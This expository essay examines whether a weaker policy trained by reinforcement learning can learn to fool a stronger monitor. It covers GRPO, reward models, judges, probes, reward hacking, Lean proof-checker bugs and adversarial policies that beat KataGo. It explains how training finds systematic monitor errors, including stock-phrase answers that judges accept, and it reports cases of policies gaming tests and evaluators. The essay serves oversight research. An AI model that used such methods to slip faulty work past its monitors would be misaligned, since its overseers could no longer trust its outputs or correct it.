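# Can a Weaker Policy Learn to Fool a Stronger Monitor?

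## Policies, monitors and training signals

In AI safety research, a monitor is a model that scores, accepts or flags the outputs of another model, called the policy. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. In that field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are pieces of text. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the software running it samples one.

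Developers use monitors because people cannot read text as fast as models produce it. The step count and batch size in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) imply that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 5.3 million sampled answers to train a single model, R1-Zero. Simple programs could check those answers because the questions had definite solutions. Most language model output cannot be checked this way, so a second model scores it, and training pushes the policy toward whatever that model scores highly. Many researchers study what happens when the policy is the stronger of the two. When the monitor is stronger, whether it can easily supervise the policy depends on how training uses its scores.

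### How training uses a score

In reinforcement learning, a language model, called the policy, produces outputs and something scores them. An optimizer then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats. The score is a single number that doesn't include the reason an output earned it, so a faulty answer is reinforced as strongly as a good one with the same score.

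Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used version of the loop and a fairly simple one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each question the policy produces a group of answers, 64 in that work and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. Each answer gets a score, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. *COPO* (2025), a paper on a variant of the method, describes the rule as making answers above the group's average more likely and answers below it less likely. The older standard method, PPO, needed an extra network about as large as the policy to estimate the expected score. GRPO estimates it from the group's scores instead.

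Suppose a monitor gives one answer out of sixteen a score of 1 and the other fifteen a score of 0. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the accepted answer has an advantage of roughly +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. If the monitor had accepted eight answers, each of those would have an advantage of only +1. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one, even if it is a faulty answer that the monitor happened to pass. If all sixteen answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) discusses. So an error in the monitor can steer GRPO only when some answers in a group benefit from it and others do not.

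GRPO limits how much the policy changes in two ways. It clips each update, which caps how much a single step can gain by making an answer more or less probable. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. The penalty is based on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the reference model's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the reference model. If the policy hasn't changed, the KL divergence is zero. If the policy stops producing outputs that made up 90% of the reference model's probability, and keeps the proportions among the rest, the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

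With that price included, training maximizes

average score − β × KL divergence

where β sets how much movement costs. Developers have a particular reason to pay for staying close. A learned scorer is most reliable on text like the text it learned from, and strong optimization drives the policy toward outputs that were scarce in that data, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain in their survey. How tight the leash is varies a lot. *DeepSeekMath* set β at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* set it at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty there limited the pace of change more than the total distance.

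A monitor's scores can also shape outputs without training. In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n outputs from an unchanged policy, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of final outputs away from the policy's own by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can pick only from what the policy already produces, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the policy and samples from the result, so it can reach outputs that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

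### Three kinds of monitor

A reward model is trained on preference data to give each output a numerical score. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that the first is preferred. The scores are adjusted until those probabilities fit the labels.

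The labels can come from a model instead of people. DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers for its helpfulness reward model and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare them. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, discarded the near-ties, and kept preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths. The random order guards against bias toward one position, and the matched lengths guard against a reward model that learns to favor long answers.

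Such leanings matter because the policy learns them. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in their metaphors. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute report, summarizes the cause: OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned these creatures, which OpenAI had not intended.

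A judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade outputs. It needs instructions but no preference data. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave their judge a description of the task and a general account of cheating, and had it return a score from 0 to 10. The judge was Qwen3 235B, which has almost sixty times as many weights as their policy, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3-4B.

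A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the policy's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while it produces text, and returns the probability that something is wrong. Wong and colleagues trained probes on examples from outside the task and set the threshold so that a probe wrongly flagged about 5 percent of acceptable outputs on a validation set. A probe has almost no ability of its own and detects only what the policy's network has already computed, so it is awkward to call a probe stronger or weaker than the policy.

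### Where the monitor stands

The same judge can do three quite different jobs, and the risk of fooling it changes with the job.

A monitor's score can be the whole reward. In *DeepSeekMath*, a reward model scored every answer, and those scores were the policy's only training signal apart from the KL penalty. Any error in such a monitor is also an error in the policy's training goal. Developers often freeze the monitor, meaning they do not update it while the policy trains. *DeepSeekMath* also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's newer outputs mixed with 10 percent of older data, on the grounds that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed.

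The monitor can also provide a penalty on top of another reward. Wong and colleagues' coding task gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the unit tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, but it has a loophole that lets a program interfere with its own tests. The monitor is meant to flag such programs, and a flag lowers the policy's reward. The incentive to cheat comes from the task, and the monitor only discourages it. Training can reduce the penalties by making the policy solve more problems honestly, or by making it cheat in ways that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues also tried a milder method, screening, which removes flagged outputs from the training data instead of lowering their reward. Screening gives the policy less information about the monitor, though the policy still learns from outputs that the monitor misses.

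Finally, a monitor can check outputs after training without giving the policy any feedback. Rogero distinguishes this use from training for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When used only for detection, they can reveal cheating, but once developers build them into the training signal, the model may keep cheating while its reasoning stops showing it. A policy that has never received a monitor's scores cannot have learned from them, so if it fools the monitor, the cause is something else, perhaps habits from other training. But a developer who resamples rejected outputs until one passes is running something close to best-of-n against the monitor, which selects for the monitor's errors even though the policy never changes.

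### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot and gave feedback on its attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video.

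The survey by Wang and colleagues defines reward hacking as optimization moving the policy toward outputs that raise the proxy used in training but lower the true objective. Neither version of the definition mentions intent. The robot presumably had none, and simply tried many positions, one of which scored well.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. In a later stage of 1,700 steps, the company used preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

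In the robot experiment, the robot fooled its human evaluators even though they were far more capable by any general measure.

### The usual question and its reverse

Researchers call a model untrusted when they cannot rule out that it will produce faulty or harmful outputs whenever these get past the monitor. The label applies regardless of motive, so it covers both a model that schemes and one that has merely picked up a bad habit because the habit was rewarded. A separate literature on AI control describes protocols for deploying untrusted models safely.

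Most research on oversight pairs an untrusted policy with a weaker monitor. This field is called scalable oversight, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes its aim as finding protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers focus on weaker supervisors because companies are trying to build systems that surpass people at most tasks, at which point a human supervisor would be the weaker party. The newest model also tends to be the strongest, which leaves only older or smaller models to check it. Some proposals, such as debate, try to compensate by setting strong models against each other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the contest is meant to surface information that a weaker judge may otherwise miss. Such protocols are still largely confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*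 (2026) found no documented case of a frontier AI lab using them in production.

The opposite pairing, a weaker policy and a stronger monitor, gets little attention, and researchers sometimes explicitly exclude it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models oversight as a game between a trusted Guard and a Houdini that tries to evade it. Its analysis of chains of overseers assumes that the Houdini has higher general ability, because otherwise a trusted model stronger than the target is already available and "oversight is unnecessary". That assumption is reasonable for studying how to extend trust from weaker models to stronger ones, but it would need evidence as a general claim about monitors.

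The reversed question is whether a policy trained against a stronger monitor can learn to produce outputs that are faulty by an independent standard but that the monitor reliably accepts. A monitor counts as stronger if it exceeds the policy on some stated measure, such as size or skill at the task. Every monitor makes occasional mistakes, so the surprising result would be a false acceptance rate (the share of faulty outputs that the monitor passes) that starts low and climbs as the policy trains.

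There are decent reasons to expect that training would not make a weaker policy better at fooling a stronger monitor. A monitor that can do the task itself can compare its own answer with the policy's. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, so a stronger model should be able to do it comfortably. And a stronger model could presumably devise, and so anticipate, any trick that a weaker one could. But the stronger side can still lose. Engels and colleagues rate their players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Under the Elo formula, a Guard (the monitor) rated 400 points higher at the game in question wins about 91 percent of the time, so the weaker side wins about one game in eleven even before any training against the Guard.

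The argument about checking has a known gap. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) argues that an overseer can struggle to reward an agent properly even when the overseer is smarter, because the agent may have had thoughts that the overseer has not. In one example, the agent hands in part of a grid for a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions, and the overseer should reward it only if that part belongs to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions will not match the agent's part, so it cannot tell whether the agent had a full solution. Access to the agent's thought process would help if the overseer could understand it. The example shows that a more capable overseer can still fail to judge an agent's work, but it is contrived to be hard to check, and a strong monitor could often have caught the faults found in ordinary code or medical advice.

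The argument about anticipation has a different weakness, because a policy trained with reinforcement learning doesn't need to think of a trick to learn it. Each full run of Wong and colleagues' coding experiment sampled 256 outputs at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. GRPO reinforces the outputs that score above their group's average, including any that do so by accident. A monitor's skill at the task (its capability) may differ from its accuracy on outputs that training has selected to score well (its robustness).

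## What it means to be more capable and what it means to be fooled

Calling a monitor "more capable" than a policy can mean that it is larger, better at the task, more accurate on a test set, or harder to exploit.

Size is the easiest measure of capability to report, because anyone can compare two parameter counts without running either model. But a parameter count shows how much a network could store, not what it learned in training. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of scoring errors in reinforcement learning and conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer.

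A monitor can also be better at the policy's own task. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a pass rate, the share of correct answers when a model answers each problem 64 times. This tests the monitor as if it were a policy, without having it grade anything.

Static accuracy is how often a monitor grades outputs correctly on a fixed set, before any policy trains against it. A monitor that accepts everything is 95 percent accurate on a set where 95 percent of the outputs are good, so Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good outputs accepted and the share of faulty outputs rejected. This average still combines two very different errors. One reward model in Gupta and Joshi's survey wrongly accepted 2.0 percent of faulty answers and wrongly rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 79 percent.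 A language-model judge, on another test set, wrongly accepted 33.6 percent and wrongly rejected 16.2 percent, for a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent. The two scores are close, but the judge accepted faulty answers about seventeen times as often.

Robustness is the monitor's accuracy on outputs selected or trained to score well with it. A fixed test set can only partly measure robustness, because many of those outputs don't exist until a policy starts producing them. High skill doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that beat a superhuman Go AI but lose to amateurs.

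### When a policy has fooled a monitor

A policy fools a monitor when training or selection has shifted it toward faulty outputs that the monitor reliably accepts. An output is faulty if it fails the gold standard, the independent reference an experiment uses to decide whether an output is good. Getting faulty outputs accepted by luck doesn't count, because the policy has to get more of them accepted by changing what it produces.

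*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Random errors don't depend on the question or the output, beyond whether the output is good. Systematic errors depend on other features of the question and output, such as whether the answer contains a particular keyword. Random error rates stay constant through training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid those errors.

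Suppose two monitors each accept 5 percent of a policy's faulty outputs and never reject a good one. The random monitor gives every faulty output a 5 percent chance of passing, regardless of its content. The patterned monitor accepts every faulty output of one recognizable kind, such as those that cite an invented source, and rejects all other faulty outputs. Before training, that kind makes up 5 percent of the policy's faulty outputs. On a test set of 1,000 such outputs, each monitor passes about 50, so their static accuracy is about the same.

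Suppose we now train the policy with GRPO. In a group of sixteen faulty answers, either monitor accepts at least one about 56 percent of the time, and the update reinforces whatever it accepted. The random monitor accepts different kinds of faulty answers, so over many groups the updates favor no kind over another. The patterned monitor accepts only answers that cite invented sources, so those answers become more common. Once all of the policy's faulty answers cite invented sources, the patterned monitor accepts 100 percent of them, while the random monitor would still accept 5 percent.

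The arithmetic behind this is a weighted average:

false acceptance rate = sum, over kinds of faulty output, of (share of that kind × the monitor's acceptance rate for it)

Training changes how often the policy produces each kind of output. If the monitor accepts every kind equally often, this doesn't affect the overall acceptance rate. Otherwise, the overall rate can rise as high as the monitor's acceptance rate for the most often accepted kind that the policy can learn to produce.

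Random errors still hurt training, though usually only modestly. In the example, a good output scores 1 and a faulty one averages 0.05. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so only the gap between the two scores matters, and it has shrunk from 1 to 0.95. In general, the gap is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, a quantity called Youden's J. According to Gupta and Joshi, random errors mostly slow learning while J is positive, although they also lower the final accuracy if the training budget is fixed or there is a KL penalty.

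Egashira and colleagues tested the distinction by planting errors in a perfect checker and training small models on sums of decimals. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a range around the right one, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. The researchers then halved the range, leaving only answers on one side of the true value. This checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained against it ended up worse. Because the planted errors were simple, the experiment shows what systematic errors can do, but not how common they are in real monitors.

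A frozen judge that always gives the same verdict on the same text makes no random errors in this strict sense, and Wong and colleagues simulated theirs. Such a judge's errors matter if they share a feature that the policy can reproduce on new prompts. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

A rising acceptance rate can also mean that the policy has improved, and so can a rising *false* acceptance rate, the share of faulty outputs that the monitor accepts. Suppose 800 of a policy's 1,000 outputs are faulty, 720 of them blatantly and 80 subtly, and the monitor catches every blatant fault but only half of the subtle ones. It accepts 40 of the 800, or 5 percent. If training replaces the blatantly faulty outputs with good ones, 80 faulty outputs remain and the monitor still accepts 40, so its false acceptance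 rate is now 50 percent. The policy hasn't become better at fooling the monitor, because the same number of faulty outputs get through as before. Researchers studying fooling should therefore also report accepted faulty outputs as a share of all outputs.

Tampering with a monitor is different from fooling it. Gupta and Joshi treat access that lets a policy alter its checker, or the checker's surroundings, as a source of error separate from mistakes in the checker's judgement. A policy that uses such access changes the monitor instead of getting an output past it, so making the monitor a better judge wouldn't help. One experiment can involve both tampering and fooling. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, a program that interferes with its own tests is tampering with them, but it can't alter the judge that reads it. If the judge passes the program, the policy has fooled the judge.

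Fooling a monitor, like reward hacking, doesn't require intent. Calling an output deceptive in the ordinary sense makes a claim about why the policy produced it, which acceptance rates aren't enough to establish.

### From capability to safety, premise by premise

The case for expecting a stronger monitor to be safe runs like this:

1. The monitor does the task better than the policy.
2. So it can recognize any faulty output that the policy can produce.
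3. So training cannot find a kind of faulty output that the monitor reliably accepts.

Researchers can often show that the monitor is more capable than the policy, but only on average. A monitor that solves 90 percent of a set of problems does better overall than a policy that solves 60 percent, but on the 10 percent it fails to solve, it has no correct answer of its own to compare with the policy's.

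Zhou and colleagues directly tested whether models that are better at solving problems are also better at recognizing wrong answers. They had 15 models, from 2 billion weights up to GPT-4o, solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then had every model grade every other model's answers without seeing the correct ones. Much of what they found supports the argument. Grading accuracy rose with solving ability, nearly in a straight line overall, and weaker models' errors were easier to catch. The 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 rejected 68 percent of the faulty mathematics solutions from the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1, but only 17 percent of those from Qwen3-32B, which is much better at solving the problems than the Llama model.

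But the larger model still accepted about a third of the faulty solutions from a model with a ninth of its weights, even though nobody had trained the smaller model to fool it. Greater skill hardly helped graders on hard problems, which the models solved between 10 and 30 percent of the time on average. As graders became more able, their balanced accuracy levelled off around 65 percent in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two subjects.

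Weak models' errors are easy to catch because more of them are on the surface. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often make errors such as contradicting themselves, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason from it consistently. If graders rely on surface errors, training against a grader would penalize those errors first. A weak policy might learn to avoid them, making its remaining faults harder to see, without getting better at the task. This is an inference, since none of the models in the study were trained against a grader.

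A monitor can also miss things in use that it is able to recognize. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers gave judges answers with no content, only a symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of them on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0 percent. A model that can solve mathematics problems can surely notice that an answer is missing, but Llama-3-70B often didn't when acting as a judge.

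#### Is checking easier than producing?

Defenders of the argument can reply that a monitor doesn't need to be much better at the task if checking is easier than producing. For example, checking a number's two prime factors only requires multiplying them, while finding them can be infeasible. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests a small language model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. After training, the model accurately distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct one.

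*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar advantage on harder material. Three models graded the individual steps of their own solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, and on nearly all problems each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a fairly low bar, since a grader that called every step correct would score exactly the share of steps written correctly. The few exceptions also matter, even though they barely affect an average, because training can concentrate on whatever cases the monitor gets wrong.

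The advantage also varies by task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites documented cases in which models are better at generating than at verifying. Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics call for a proof of a general statement rather than an object, such as a graph, that a program can quickly test.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) suggests why. It splits checking into two steps, searching for a possible error and confirming that it is real. Confirming is the easier step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) observes that language models that fail to locate an error in reasoning can often correct it once told where it is. Checking a factorization into two primes requires no search, because a single multiplication tests the whole answer. In a long argument or a large program, the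 error could be anywhere, and the monitor has to find it unaided before it can confirm it.

#### From recognizing to resisting training

If a monitor recognized every faulty output, training could never find one that it accepts, and the conclusion would follow. Real monitors recognize most faulty outputs at best, which isn't enough to support the conclusion. The patterned monitor above recognized 95 percent of faulty outputs before training and none by the end. But a monitor doesn't have to recognize every faulty output to be safe. The random monitor also missed 5 percent at the start, and training could not make it miss more.

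A better defense of the conclusion relies on the policy's weakness. To exploit an error, a policy must first produce an output that triggers it, and Gupta and Joshi note that some policies are too weak to do so. A weak policy paired with a strong monitor may therefore be safe if the monitor's errors are hard to trigger. This has to be shown for each pair, because almost any policy can trigger an error that requires only a stock phrase.

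### The limiting case of a sound checker

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates the condition it checks. Proof checkers are the standard example. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or model writes a theorem as a formal statement and its proof as code. A core program called the kernel then checks the proof, and any proof it accepts is a valid proof of that exact statement.

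The kernel doesn't search for proofs, so it is a far weaker problem-solver than any policy it checks. But if the kernel is sound, it will never accept an invalid proof, however long a policy trains on its verdicts. This is possible because every step of a proof is explicit and can be checked mechanically, so the kernel doesn't have to guess where an error might be. It may reject a good argument that the policy failed to write out properly, but a false rejection doesn't count as being fooled.

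Soundness does not guarantee that a formal statement means what its author intended. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems from five widely used benchmarks and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases produced a machine-checkable certificate that the statement was unprovable or vacuous. One vacuous problem had contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could reach the conclusion without doing the intended mathematics. Lean's conventions cause other errors. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero.

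Experts writing about famous problems make such mistakes too. *h1* (2026), a paper on an automated prover, describes a formal conjecture about the four-dimensional sphere that omitted the Hausdorff condition, which says that any two distinct points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Without this condition, the statement also applied to strange spaces, and one of them refuted it as written but didn't refute the intended conjecture. Sometimes the mistake is in the informal source. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that attempts to formalize Problem 978, a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős, showed that it needed several hypotheses missing from the original wording.

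A proof of a misstated theorem is a faulty output because it doesn't solve the intended problem, but a sound checker accepts it every time. Usually the policy can't spread this error, because it doesn't choose the statements and gains only on the defective ones. This limit is weaker when a model also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and only 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct.

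The checker is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two that could make the kernel accept any theorem, including false ones. Patrick Hulin found one with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs, which uses a tool called Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The other bug did affect Comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Ramana Kumar had used this second bug in an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple arithmetic process. The developers fixed it one hour after the bug report, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. An independent checker, nanoda, did not share the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could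 exploit both that bug and a separate one in nanoda.

Policies can run into such bugs during ordinary training. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, depended on a bug in one of Lean's proof-search commands. The command reported success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems with this in mind. Only the source code of a proof leaves the container where the model works. Comparator then checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match a trusted copy, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom still list the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as things users have to trust. The formal statements need a different kind of check.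 Software had translated 18 of them from ordinary mathematical English, and Bloom reviewed each one against the original problem.

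## Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

Few monitors offer a guarantee like a proof checker's, so researchers usually have to test a model's robustness by training something against it. Some of the most thorough work of this kind uses games, because a game has a definite winner. Researchers can measure how well a program plays in general and, separately, how well it plays against an opponent trained only to beat it.

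Such an opponent is called an adversarial policy, and the fixed program it trains against is called the victim. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained several adversarial policies for contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had already trained for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, which here meant practice against past versions of its training opponent. The adversarial blocker trained for 20 million time steps. It had no access to the runner's network and was rewarded only at the end of each round, based on whether it had won.

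An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of rounds against this runner. The adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78 percent of rounds, but it beat the adversarial blocker 99 percent of the time. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of rounds, so looking strange wasn't enough, and training had found the particular strange postures that made the runner fail.

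The method didn't work everywhere. In a sumo contest between humanoids, where a player loses by falling over, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of rounds, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It also did poorly when the wrestlers were four-legged robots. The adversary's joint positions then supplied only 15 of the numbers in the victim's input, compared with 24 for a humanoid. Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its input.

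### What a best response can gain

The normal runner is better than the masked one by ordinary tests, but only the masked runner beats the adversary. Results like this suggest non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. No single ranking of skill can predict who wins in such a game.

Exploitability measures how badly a player can do even if it ranks highly. It compares the player's result against its best response, the opposing strategy that does it the most damage, with the result when both sides play perfectly:

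exploitability = value of the game under perfect play − player's expected result against its best response

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, two perfect players each average 0. A player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who always picks paper, so their exploitability is 1. A player who picks uniformly at random averages 0 against any opponent, so their exploitability is 0.

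Ordinary matches can badly understate exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) set a nearly perfect program against a poorly trained one in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The better program won only about 30 percent of what a best response could have won. Exploitability also doesn't always reflect how well a program plays, since a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to learn an exploit.

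Nobody can calculate an exact best response in Go, because that would require going through roughly 10^170 decision points. But once one player is fixed, the other faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and its performance after training gives a lower bound on the fixed player's exploitability. A policy training against a frozen monitor faces the same kind of problem, and if the monitor's score is the whole reward, training is a search for the best response to that monitor.

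Timbers and colleagues tried this on their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In Go, they found an effective exploit no matter how much the victim searched, although more search made the exploit slower to learn. In chess, they could exploit an early version of the victim but none of the later ones. The later chess networks weren't especially strong, and on their own they couldn't beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never won a game by accident, so it had nothing to learn from.

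### The attack on KataGo

Gleave and colleagues' robots were not especially skilled, so perhaps better players would not have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo's neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates the probability of winning. Before moving, the program can also search, following promising lines of play and evaluating the positions they lead to. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a top-100 European player without search, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

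The attackers had grey-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary started from random weights and trained by repeatedly playing against a fixed version of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it ordinary Go. When it searched ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.

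A random player loses practically every game to KataGo, and the same problem is probably why the chess attack failed. Wang and colleagues got around it with a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish versions of the network from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against an early, weak one. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version. Once it reached the final version, the curriculum kept increasing the amount of search the victim used.

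Training a better Go player than KataGo would also have produced wins, but it wouldn't have revealed a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing power the adversary used and looked for non-transitivity, where the adversary beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo beats.

Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. KataGo had trained under the same computer Go scoring rules, but a Go player could fairly call these wins a technicality because they depended on those rules. Timbers and colleagues' exploit also depended on scoring, and they note that human players would have counted those games as wins for AlphaZero.

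Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated the training and got a second adversary, which won by drawing KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. Because KataGo lost the stones, scoring conventions don't explain these wins.

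The second adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program when the program played without search, and 95.7 percent of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits per move. The adversary won 97.3 percent against the unpatched program at that setting, so the patch hadn't created the weakness. More search reduced KataGo's losses slowly. The unpatched program still lost 82 percent of games with a million visits per move and 72 percent with ten million. The 72 percent figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 percent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

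KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning these games at above 99 percent until late in play. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. Their networks are also small, with 6 blocks of 96 channels, while the victim's has 40 blocks of 256. The number of weights in a block grows with the square of its channels, so the adversary's network is very roughly a fiftieth the size of KataGo's. Training still took a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that the second adversary used 14 percent as much as KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to about 10 percent.

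The weakness is simple enough for people to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, Pelrine beat one of the top bots on a Go server in 14 of 15 games. The bot ran KataGo, and Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

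In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo without using the exploit. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that he received two free stones and extra time because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the other two. The best human player needed a two-stone head start to win by playing well, whereas Pelrine could win with the exploit even after giving his opponent nine stones. The programs and time limits differed, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

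### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo using just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings, but only 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

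Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later versions of KataGo and built two defended programs of their own. The table shows their results and those of Wang and colleagues, for adversaries trained or retrained against each victim. The last column compares the adversary's total training with the victim's, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Adversary's wins, victim at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, victim at 65,536 visits | Adversary's share of victim's training compute |
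|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defense for longer | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defense for longer | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer network | – | 78% | 467% |

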